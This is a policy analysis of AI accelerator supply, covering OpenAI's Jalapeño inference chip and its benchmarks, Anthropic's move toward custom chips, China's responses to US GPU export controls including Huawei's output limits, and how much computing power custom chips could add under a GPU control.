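OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño capacity. Each group of 128 chips, together with its host computers, draws about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power roughly 80,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. That is about 0.3% of the accelerators DIGITIMES expects to be shipped in 2027. OpenAI plans to reach gigawatts over several generations.

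#### What OpenAI built

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip only runs trained models. OpenAI designed it to move as little data as possible. Its cores work in groups, each with quick access to its own section of memory, and a dedicated network combines their results. A GPU core usually reaches memory through a more complicated system, which adds delays. Programmers must hide those delays by giving the core a lot of work at once.

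Jalapeño's processor is a single large die made on a 3 nm TSMC process. Its revised version can do 13.4 quadrillion operations a second in a 4-bit format and draws 700 watts. Each of the two dies in Nvidia's new Rubin GPU does 17.5 quadrillion and draws 900 to 1,150 watts. Jalapeño therefore does about a quarter more arithmetic per watt than Rubin at full power, and about the same at Rubin's lower power setting.

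The chip's memory supplies 15.4 trillion bytes a second. By the roofline formula, arithmetic speed limits a task only if the task performs more than about 870 operations per byte moved from memory. Generating answers for a few users at a time takes far fewer, so memory speed matters more for that work than the chip's advertised arithmetic speed.

OpenAI also made the chip more flexible than much of the press coverage suggested. Many operators assign some accelerators to reading prompts and others to writing answers, but OpenAI uses the same chips for both. Specialised groups would be more efficient if the mix of work stayed the same, but it changes during the day and between model generations, so one group can sit idle while work queues for the other. This flexibility gives OpenAI some protection if models change before most of the chips arrive.

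#### How it performed

SemiAnalysis tested Jalapeño with InferenceX, its benchmark for running models. The benchmark compares a system's total output with the speed each user gets, because serving more people at once usually increases the total but makes each person wait longer. Prompts were about 8,000 tokens (word-pieces) long and answers about 1,000. OpenAI ran three models whose weights anyone can download: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and its own GPT-OSS.

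Jalapeño beat Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on output per megawatt in almost every setting. On GPT-OSS, it produced nearly twice as much per megawatt as the best result from the Blackwell-based GB200. With a single user, it generated more than 700 tokens a second on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI itself reported up to 1.9 times as much work per watt and 3.6 times lower latency, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* (2026). Shan and colleagues also confirmed that the models' scores on a set of maths problems matched those on Nvidia chips, so OpenAI hadn't gained the speed by making the calculations too rough.

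Rubin is a better comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and was already starting to ship in August 2026. Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt than the best public Rubin results, but the two had nearly the same output per dollar of total cost.

The Nvidia systems had a large advantage in these comparisons because they used speculative decoding, in which a quick method predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Shan and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. Jalapeño matched Rubin on cost without it, so adding it could put OpenAI's chip well ahead on cost.

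#### Why the results are still provisional

SemiAnalysis watched the tests in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied the numbers and SemiAnalysis didn't run its full set of benchmarks. Each test consisted of a single prompt and a single answer, whereas AI agents work through long tasks in many steps, which requires the system to store and retrieve much more. SemiAnalysis has a harder benchmark for agents, AgentX, but Jalapeño had no results on it. OpenAI also didn't show the chip running the newest and largest open models, which are harder to set up on new hardware. Because Jalapeño is an inference chip, the tests don't show how well OpenAI could train a frontier model without GPUs.

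Timing could also cancel out part of the advantage. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, new GPUs in late 2027 will do about 1.4 times as much work per dollar as those of August 2026, and Jalapeño would need to improve by the same amount to keep pace with Nvidia. Speculative decoding alone could provide more than that, and the revised chip also does about 25% more work per watt than the one tested. But Nvidia's software for Rubin was immature too, so Rubin's results should also improve.

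I would put Jalapeño's cost relative to GPUs somewhat below 1 for serving customers, without much confidence in how far below.

### Nvidia's software advantage

Even a good chip is of little use without software, and Nvidia's chips have the most. CUDA, released in 2007, is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and a huge collection of tested tools and routines has been built around it. AI developers rely on kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices on a particular chip. To move a kernel tuned for an Nvidia GPU to a TPU or Jalapeño, engineers have to rewrite it, check that its results still match, and tune it until the new chip runs near its full speed. For training, they also have to keep thousands of chips synchronized.

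If moving to a new chip takes 100 engineers one year, at $500,000 each, the move would cost $50 million. For a developer moving work that costs $1 billion a year, that is 5% of one year's bill, which is tolerable if the new chip is much cheaper. For a startup with a $50 million bill, the move would cost as much as a year of computing. CUDA has therefore probably been better at keeping small customers on Nvidia chips than large ones. Google and Anthropic had the money and engineers to train frontier models on non-Nvidia chips before AI could write much of the code.

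AI now makes the move faster for everyone. OpenAI writes its Jalapeño kernels in low-level code, and some are around 3,000 lines long. At first its engineers worked on them alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but a more powerful internal version then took over much of the work. When OpenAI agreed to run the benchmark, it had no kernels for the unusual memory-saving method in DeepSeek's models. Codex wrote working, efficient ones without help from the company's kernel engineers. In less than two weeks, Jalapeño's output more than doubled in some settings.

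OpenAI also designed Jalapeño expecting Codex to do the difficult part of the programming, so it could accept a chip that is harder to program in return for higher potential speed. The chip's cores depend on requesting data from memory at just the right moment, which is tedious and hard for human programmers to work out.

Shan and colleagues conclude that CUDA's advantage is "potentially dead". The evidence supports this for a frontier developer that wants to run a small number of models. The evidence is weaker for training, which OpenAI's Jalapeño chip doesn't do, and for companies without OpenAI's experience, since OpenAI also created the programming language it uses for the chip. Few companies control as much of their hardware and software as OpenAI, whose hardware chief, Richard Ho, argued in an interview with Lorica (2026, *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*) that controlling more of both could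 lower costs and improve performance.

The same tools make it easier to adopt a chip someone else designed. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had used Claude to adapt its software to AMD's chips in a single weekend. AMD sells GPUs, so switching to its chips wouldn't help a developer escape a control that covered all GPUs, but the same approach should work for TPUs or Trainium. A government shouldn't assume that the work of adapting software will keep developers on GPUs for years after a control begins.

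### Anthropic and other companies' custom chips

Anthropic reached the frontier without designing its own chips or relying only on GPUs. It rents nearly all its computing power, mostly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had at least 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Project Rainier's Trainium2 chips could have supplied up to half of that computing power. Anthropic also rented TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and additional Trainium chips.

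In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to large expansions with both its main suppliers. Amazon's expansion was to bring a gigawatt of Trainium capacity into operation by the end of the year. Anthropic also added the GPU cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier, then rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which had Nvidia GPUs equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s. Hourly GPU prices had risen about 30% in 2026. Because it could use several kinds of chip, Anthropic could take whatever capacity it found.

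On 10 April, Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering its own chip in response to the shortage, but had no design or dedicated team and might never build it. Liu then reported that the company had started early work on a chip and was talking to Samsung about manufacturing it. Anthropic confirmed on 5 August that it was building an in-house chip team, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. The company said it would keep using hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

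The job advert offered $320,000 to $485,000 a year and asked for people who had already taken a chip into production and could make major decisions without a large organisation behind them, 卜 reported in *Anthropic确认组建自研AI芯片团队，采用“多芯片”策略支撑Claude扩张*. Later that month Anthropic hired a chip veteran from Google, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026).

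If Anthropic matched OpenAI's schedule from August 2026, it would reach tape-out around the end of 2027 and receive most of its chips around the end of 2029. AI tools might shorten the design phase, but Anthropic's team was still very small in November. The Trainium agreement was meant to deliver a gigawatt within nine months. For a developer facing a sudden GPU control, this difference in delivery time matters more than whether its own chip would eventually be cheaper.

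Other developers have also begun to spread their orders across suppliers. OpenAI signed a cloud deal with Google in 2025 and one with Amazon in February 2026. Meta has rented capacity from Google. Such contracts give a developer another source of computing power if GPUs become scarce, though renting from a cloud company doesn't necessarily mean renting its custom chips.

But renting doesn't always create leakage. Suppose Anthropic loses 100 units of GPU computing power and rents 60 units of TPUs that Google would otherwise have rented to someone else. Anthropic recovers 60% of its loss, but the world gains no computing power. If the extra demand leads Google to build 25 more units of TPUs, leakage is 25%. A government should worry about all 60 units if it wants to slow one developer, but only the 25 if it wants to limit total computing power.

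The supplier can also refuse to provide chips. Google and Amazon need their chips for their own products, and Google competes directly with Anthropic. If controls cut off everyone's GPUs at once, a developer that relies on a rival's chips may pay more or wait longer for them, which is a good reason to start a chip programme before any controls arrive.

### Why they do it

The obvious reason for an AI company to build its own chip is to avoid paying Nvidia's margin. OpenAI says it wants to make AI more affordable, and Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to paying Broadcom's lower margin instead of Nvidia's. But a cheap chip can still be a poor investment when electricity is scarce.

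Suppose a site with a fixed power supply costs $1 billion a year to run with GPUs and brings in $2 billion. If chips make up 60% of that cost, custom chips at half the price might cut it to $0.7 billion. But if they also did 30% less work per watt, revenue would fall to $1.4 billion and the yearly surplus would drop from $1 billion to $0.7 billion. Custom chips that cost the same as GPUs but did 50% more work per watt would raise the surplus from $1 billion to $2 billion, assuming customers bought all the extra output at the same price.

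Electricity seems to have shaped the design of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip more than price did. Shan and colleagues report that electricity limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does, so the chip's designers aimed for the most output per megawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that GPUs are worth paying more for on the same grounds. He has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is not wrong. OpenAI's results suggest that a custom chip can beat GPUs on that measure.

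Supply matters most for Anthropic. Its first steps towards a chip followed a shortage of processors, which is the nearest thing American developers have had to a quota. Developers responded by first renting from more suppliers and then designing chips, and I expect they would do the same under a quota. The shortage is an imperfect test, because a developer could still get more GPUs by paying enough, which a quota would prevent.

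It is harder to judge how closely these chips fit their developers' own models. OpenAI says that its researchers' knowledge of frontier models informed the design of Jalapeño, and Anthropic plans to design its chip and models together. Yet Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño is a general inference chip that ran other companies' models very well. OpenAI seems to have benefited from knowing what language models need in general. Later generations of the chip might fit its own models more closely.

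I found no sign that any of these companies built a chip to escape regulation. The closest mention is from an analyst, TrendForce, whose *AI ASIC Market Outlook* lists geopolitics among the reasons custom chips will gain share but doesn't specify which companies or policies. In its announcement, OpenAI talks about efficiency, cost and speed, while Anthropic talks about making Claude faster and more efficient at scale.

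This is weak evidence about what they would do under a control. American developers faced no domestic cap on GPUs, and a company that wanted to avoid one would have good reason not to say so publicly. Developers would also still have their other motives for building custom chips, and a control would strengthen some of those motives.

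## What did Chinese companies do when they lost access to the best GPUs?

Chinese AI companies mostly replaced the missing GPUs with other GPUs. They bought slower models that Nvidia designed for China, smuggled in faster ones, and rented more in foreign data centres. Chinese chips took longer to arrive and supplied about a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies around the end of 2025. Most of that third came from Huawei, which sells its chips to other companies. The chips that Alibaba and Baidu designed supplied only about 3% of the total.

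### What they could still buy

Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best GPUs until October 2022. The United States then tightened its rules several times, and Nvidia redesigned the products it sold in China to comply. The purchase figures up to April 2025 come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up China's chips from every known channel.

| Period | Best GPUs a Chinese company could lawfully import | Estimated purchases |
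|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | Nvidia A100, AMD MI250X | 198,000 A100s, 3,000 MI250Xs |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia A800 and H800 | 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Nvidia H20, AMD MI308X | 1.5 million H20s, 32,500 MI308Xs |
| April to December 2025 | H20 again from the summer, under licence | Very few |
| From January 2026 | Nvidia H200, under licence | Probably few |

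The first rule restricted chips based on both their arithmetic speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections, left the arithmetic speed almost unchanged, and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. A year later, the US government closed this loophole with much stricter limits on arithmetic speed.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth than an H100 (4 trillion bytes a second, compared with 3.35 trillion). The 1.5 million H20s equal about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. The speed at which a model generates answers depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so China got far more capacity for serving customers than one would estimate from arithmetic speed, the rule's measure.

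In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200 to China, and formal rules followed on 13 January 2026. According to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the US, and the chips must pass through a US laboratory so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff. They cite an estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s under these rules, which is more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026.

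China seems to have bought far fewer than that. Beijing approved imports selectively and reportedly required some buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at effectively zero in May 2026. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a higher projection from the broker Bernstein of 8% for 2026, down from 39% in 2024.

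Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for large amounts of American computing power in overseas data centres. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

### Which responses came first, and which were largest

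The table runs from the fastest response to the slowest. Sizes are in H100-equivalents, mostly from ChinaTalk.

| Response | When it started to matter | Size around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Before each rule took effect | At most 63,000 in finished GPUs, but memory for 1–2 million Huawei chips |
| Reduced-performance GPUs | Within weeks of the first rule | 400,000 |
| Renting abroad | 2023 | 1.0 million (range 0.6–1.8 million) |
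| Smuggling | Mostly 2024 | 450,000 to 660,000 |
| Buying from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese vendors | Early 2024 | 810,000 |
| More efficient models | Late 2024 | Adds no hardware |
| Designing their own chips | Programmes from 2018, small volumes since | 96,000 |

**Stockpiling** worked only for companies that saw the rules coming. The hedge fund High-Flyer, which later founded DeepSeek, had acquired thousands of A100s before the October 2022 controls (CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). Stockpiling chip parts turned out to work better. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

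**Smuggling** is hard to measure. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024. For 2025, ChinaTalk raised its estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke of a single alleged plot to smuggle $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 in total up to the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China may well have imported as much computing power illegally as legally.

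**Renting** was the largest source of compute, though the amount is also the least certain. ChinaTalk based its estimate on known projects, such as a ByteDance cluster that Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the true figure probably near the low end.

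The response that got the most attention was building **more efficient models**. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a very small cluster for a model of that quality. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses such cases to argue that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because developers can improve their algorithms instead. That is partly right, but a better algorithm also helps a rival with ten times the hardware, especially when DeepSeek publishes it.

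Chinese developers also gained some of their efficiency through distillation, training their models on answers from stronger American ones. In October 2026, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that losing this source completely would increase their lag behind the American frontier from 3–6 months to 9 months, The News International reported.

### What Moonshot's schedule shows

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects to take a year or longer between major releases if it loses all overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

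The forecast implies a rough size for what Moonshot rents. If each release takes a fixed amount of computing W and the company has computing power C, the gap between releases is

T = W / C

Doubling T means halving C, so at least half of Moonshot's useful computing power would be abroad. The assumption is crude, because the pace of releases also depends on people and ideas. The sources were also anonymous, and American companies were cracking down on distillation at the same time. Even so, the forecast suggests that Moonshot doesn't expect Huawei, smugglers or its own engineers to replace the lost computing power quickly.

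It also casts doubt on ChinaTalk's view that rented chips are unsuitable for large training runs because foreign data centres are too far away. Engineers in Beijing can train a model on chips that are all in one building in Malaysia.

Before the end of November, the new rule had led Moonshot to cancel a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. That sum would have rented about 2,400 B300s for a year at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour each. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, but the rule could push the release into 2027. Distillation safeguards had already delayed the model, so the rule would account for only part of the delay.

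### The chips that developers designed themselves

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all had their own chips before October 2022.

| Company | Start | Purpose | Latest known chip | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 2018, when it set up its chip unit T-Head | At first running models, now training too | Zhenwu M890 (May 2026) | About 470,000 chips, worth 70,500 H100s |
| Baidu | 2018, when it announced Kunlun | Search, cloud services and its Ernie models | Kunlun M100 (announced November 2025) | About 200,000 chips, worth 25,800 H100s |
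| Tencent | 2021, when it announced Zixiao | Running models | Zixiao | No published figure |
| ByteDance | Hiring chip engineers by 2021 | Running models | In development in early 2026 | No published figure |

ByteDance is the most likely case of controls pushing a developer towards building its own chip. Reuters reported in 2024 that ByteDance was working with Broadcom on an AI processor, and in February 2026 that it was talking to Samsung about manufacturing one. But by then ByteDance was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, which would have given it reason to develop its own even without controls.

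Alibaba's 470,000 chips have averaged about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they provide only a tenth as much computing power as the Ascends that Huawei has supplied. The M890 should raise the average, since Alibaba says it performs three times as well as its predecessor.

Most Chinese developers changed suppliers. Huawei and Cambricon make specialised chips, but they sell them to other companies, which makes them merchant chips. Morgan Stanley forecasts that in 2026 Huawei will have 62% of the Chinese market, Cambricon 14%, and Alibaba and Baidu roughly 5% each. The Next Web describes the change as a pivot from GPUs to custom silicon, but it counts Huawei's and Cambricon's chips as custom.

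That forecast also suggests that the in-house programmes are still small. If the market shares measure revenue, Huawei's expected $12 billion of AI chip sales implies a total market of about $19 billion, with about $1 billion each for Alibaba and Baidu. A frontier chip costs roughly half a billion dollars to design, so sales on that scale would make it hard to fund frequent new designs.

Both companies also struggle to get chips made. US controls keep Chinese designers from using overseas factories for advanced AI chips, and at home they compete with Huawei for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the HBM from China's main producer in 2026, leaving 25% for Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and everyone else.

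### How much Huawei makes

Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019, and TSMC manufactured it until American rules cut off the supply in 2020. Huawei's current series, the Ascend 950, went into mass production in March 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
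| 4-bit speed (Ascend 950, B300), operations a second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth (Ascend 950, B300), bytes a second | 1.6 or 4 trillion | 8 trillion |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be just under 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses assumptions generous to Huawei and gives similar figures: 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's grows faster.

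Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, gave a much lower number. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year, as *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reported. The figures may differ partly because Kessler was talking about production capacity, while many of the chips that Huawei finished in 2025 contained silicon that TSMC had made earlier.

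That silicon reached Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates the total at about 3 million dies, enough to make chips with the combined computing power of about a million H100s. The Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count total about 700,000 H100-equivalents, so this one enforcement failure could account for most of the computing power that appears to be home-grown.

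Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips and delivers roughly 300 quadrillion operations a second, though it draws almost four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Larger systems don't solve the chip shortage, however. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

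### What limits Huawei's output

#### The manufacturing process

Export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading foundry, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older ones. This takes longer and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead until at least 2030.

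Yield, the share of dies that work, is the other half of the problem. If defects fall at random, with D of them per square centimetre, the yield of a die with area A is about

yield = e^(−A × D)

Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The 950 uses two of about 400. If SMIC had 0.2 defects per square centimetre (a figure invented for illustration), 26% of the large dies and 45% of the small ones would work. A wafer holds about 80 of the large dies or 143 of the small ones, so it would produce 21 good large dies or 64 good small ones. The newer design would therefore get about 1.8 times as much working silicon from each wafer, though each chip is smaller.

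Huawei's Ascend chips are also slow to produce. JP Morgan estimates that each takes about eight months from raw wafer to finished processor, compared with about three for similar TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*.

#### Memory

HBM is the tighter limit for now. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) already called it the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and Epoch AI's breakdown of the 2026 output shows how Huawei is coping:

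| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A third of the chips therefore still need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Half of the chips use no HBM. The 950PR must perform about 1,250 operations per byte fetched before its arithmetic speed, rather than its memory bandwidth, becomes the limit, compared with 500 for the 950DT. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts. It is poorly suited to generating answers, and even the old H20 has 2.5 times its bandwidth.

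The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be optimistic. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as of late November, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

Chinese memory output should grow quickly. Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase production from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei could then make chips worth about a million H100s a year from Chinese memory alone. That would be only about 1% of Nvidia's output, because each Nvidia chip will by then do about nine times as much arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei would reach 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

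Huawei now plans to release its Ascend 960DT chip in early 2027, three quarters earlier than it had previously planned (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). But at the event where it announced the new date, the company also admitted that supply can't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Which models trained on Chinese chips

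Chinese developers use Chinese chips mostly to run models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes strong open models running on Ascend and Cambricon chips in China, and a few starting to be trained on them.

Training has gone less well. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that more than 90% of the models it examined were trained on Western hardware. According to the paper, the first large model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware came out in January 2024, when the speech-technology company iFlytek released Spark 3.5, trained on Ascends.

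In the most ambitious example, Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips in 2025. The model is slightly larger than DeepSeek's V3, so Huawei, at least, can train a model of that size on Ascends.

DeepSeek, by contrast, couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Its researchers had found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, which suggests that speed was not the only problem. Huawei's software, CANN, is also much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek has since spent months rewriting its core code for CANN, and every such effort shows Huawei which bugs to fix and what to improve in its next chip.

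### Did the controls speed up Chinese chips?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks the controls pushed China to make its own chips. He called the loss of the Chinese market a "horrible outcome" for the United States because it frees Chinese developers from CUDA. The sales figures fit his account. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls. Huawei's AI chip revenue should rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and its chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Hugging Face also links the controls to faster Chinese production, though it claims only a correlation.

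Huang wants to sell more chips to China, which is a reason to be cautious about his claim. A company can also win most of a market that its rival has left without producing very much. The Wire China compared a similar claim from Nvidia, about how well China can scale up its own AI systems, with an estimate that 800,000 Ascend chips would amount to 5.3% of Nvidia's processing power in 2025.

The opposing view is that China had decided to replace American chips before the 2022 GPU controls. Alibaba and Baidu started their chip programmes in 2018. By May 2021, the memory maker YMTC had had more than 800 people working full time for two years to remove American suppliers, according to CSIS's *Chip Race China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel*. However, Washington had put Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, and YMTC could reasonably expect to be next. The 2022 controls therefore can't have been the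 original cause, but earlier American pressure could have been.

The H200 licences were a rough test of whether Chinese companies were buying domestic GPUs mainly because they couldn't get better ones. If they were, they should have gone back to Nvidia in 2026. But Beijing didn't let them do so freely, and domestic suppliers were under pressure to cover up to 80% of demand. Tang and Tran conclude that the licences don't appear to be changing China's push for self-reliance. Huang could fairly reply that Beijing had learned from three years of controls not to depend on Nvidia, and that reopening sales couldn't undo that.

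Much of the disagreement goes away once demand and supply are separate. In any year,

Chinese output = min(what customers want to buy, what factories can make)

Restrictions on GPUs raise demand for Huawei's chips, while restrictions on lithography machines and HBM reduce the number it can make. In 2022 most Chinese developers preferred Nvidia chips, so weak demand limited Huawei's sales and the GPU controls probably helped it. By 2026 Huawei could sell more chips than it could make. Under those conditions, tightening GPU controls further mostly lets Huawei charge more, though the extra profit can pay for factories that increase output later.

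The GPU controls probably led Chinese companies to adopt domestic chips several years earlier than they otherwise would have, and the limits on chipmaking machines and memory then kept the volume small. A government that restricted GPUs but not chip manufacturing would speed up the adoption of alternative chips without limiting their supply.

### A rough estimate of leakage

None of these studies estimates what China would have built without controls. ChinaTalk counts existing chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations forecasts output under the current rules.

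Epoch AI comes closest to modelling a counterfactual, but it varies the memory supply and leaves the GPU controls in place. It estimates how much working high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the available memory wafers would yield, how many Huawei Ascend chips that memory would supply, and how much computing power those chips would provide, measured in H100-equivalents. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times that much HBM, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11%. This suggests that the memory controls hold back far more computing power than the in-house chip programmes have added.

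Estimating a range for leakage requires guessing how many GPUs Chinese companies would have used without the controls. Before the controls, China accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A 15–25% share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would have been 3 to 5 million. Chinese companies actually used about 1.9 million, counting bought, smuggled and rented GPUs. The controls therefore reduced the number of GPUs Chinese companies used by roughly 1.1 to 3.1 million H100-equivalents.

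| What counts as a replacement | Share that exists because of the controls | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's and Baidu's chips | None to all | 0–9% |
| All Chinese chips except Huawei's | A quarter to all | 2–19% |
| All Chinese chips | A quarter to all | 7–85% |

The middle assumptions are a loss of 2.1 million GPUs and that half of the Chinese chips exist because of the controls. They give leakage of about 2% for the in-house chips and 22% for all Chinese chips. The highest estimate, 85%, assumes that China would have made no AI chips without the controls, which is very hard to believe given the programmes of 2018 and 2019.

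The first row is the closest match to a developer designing its own chip. Its figure is low partly because Alibaba and Baidu couldn't freely use TSMC, as American developers can. The figure in the last row depends heavily on the dies that TSMC made for Huawei's proxy, and would have been much smaller if TSMC had caught the order.

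## Would custom chips add computing power or compete for the same factories?

When advanced chip factories are full, a custom chip mostly takes the place of a GPU that the same factory would have made. The developer gains computing power, other buyers lose some, and the world total barely changes. A control on GPUs changes this, because every GPU that Nvidia can't sell frees a factory slot, memory and packaging for somebody's custom chip. A control that covers more buyers frees more capacity.

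### Who can make a frontier chip

TSMC earned a record 72.5% of global foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), and Samsung was second with 5.9% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026). Those figures include older kinds of chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the most advanced production. Besides TSMC and Samsung, Intel is the only company outside China with a comparably advanced process in production, and it still makes mostly its own processors.

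| Step | Suppliers outside China | Largest supplier's position |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC has 72.5% of foundry revenue at all nodes |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers | ASML | Sole supplier |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Samsung, Intel and a few specialists | TSMC packages most large AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix made more than half in 2025 |

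Customers book this capacity far ahead. Orders for GPUs and custom AI chips kept TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines full in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). The 2 nm lines had only just begun to bring in revenue, but industry analysts cited in 钟's *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺* (2026) think customers have already booked them until 2028 or 2029. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their 2026 HBM before the year began.

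A developer with a new chip often gets manufacturing capacity through its design partner. Broadcom places Google's TPU orders with TSMC and also works with OpenAI, so OpenAI presumably competes with Google for Broadcom's share of TSMC's capacity and with Nvidia for the rest.

### What happens when supply is fixed

Suppose one input is scarce, and a custom chip uses w_C of it while a GPU uses w_G. Making one custom chip then means making w_C / w_G fewer GPUs. If the chips do p_C and p_G units of work,

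change in world computing power = p_C − p_G × w_C / w_G

Custom chips increase total computing power only if they do more work per unit of the scarce input, which means per wafer if wafers are scarce or per gigabyte of HBM if HBM is scarce. A low price or low power consumption doesn't increase the total.

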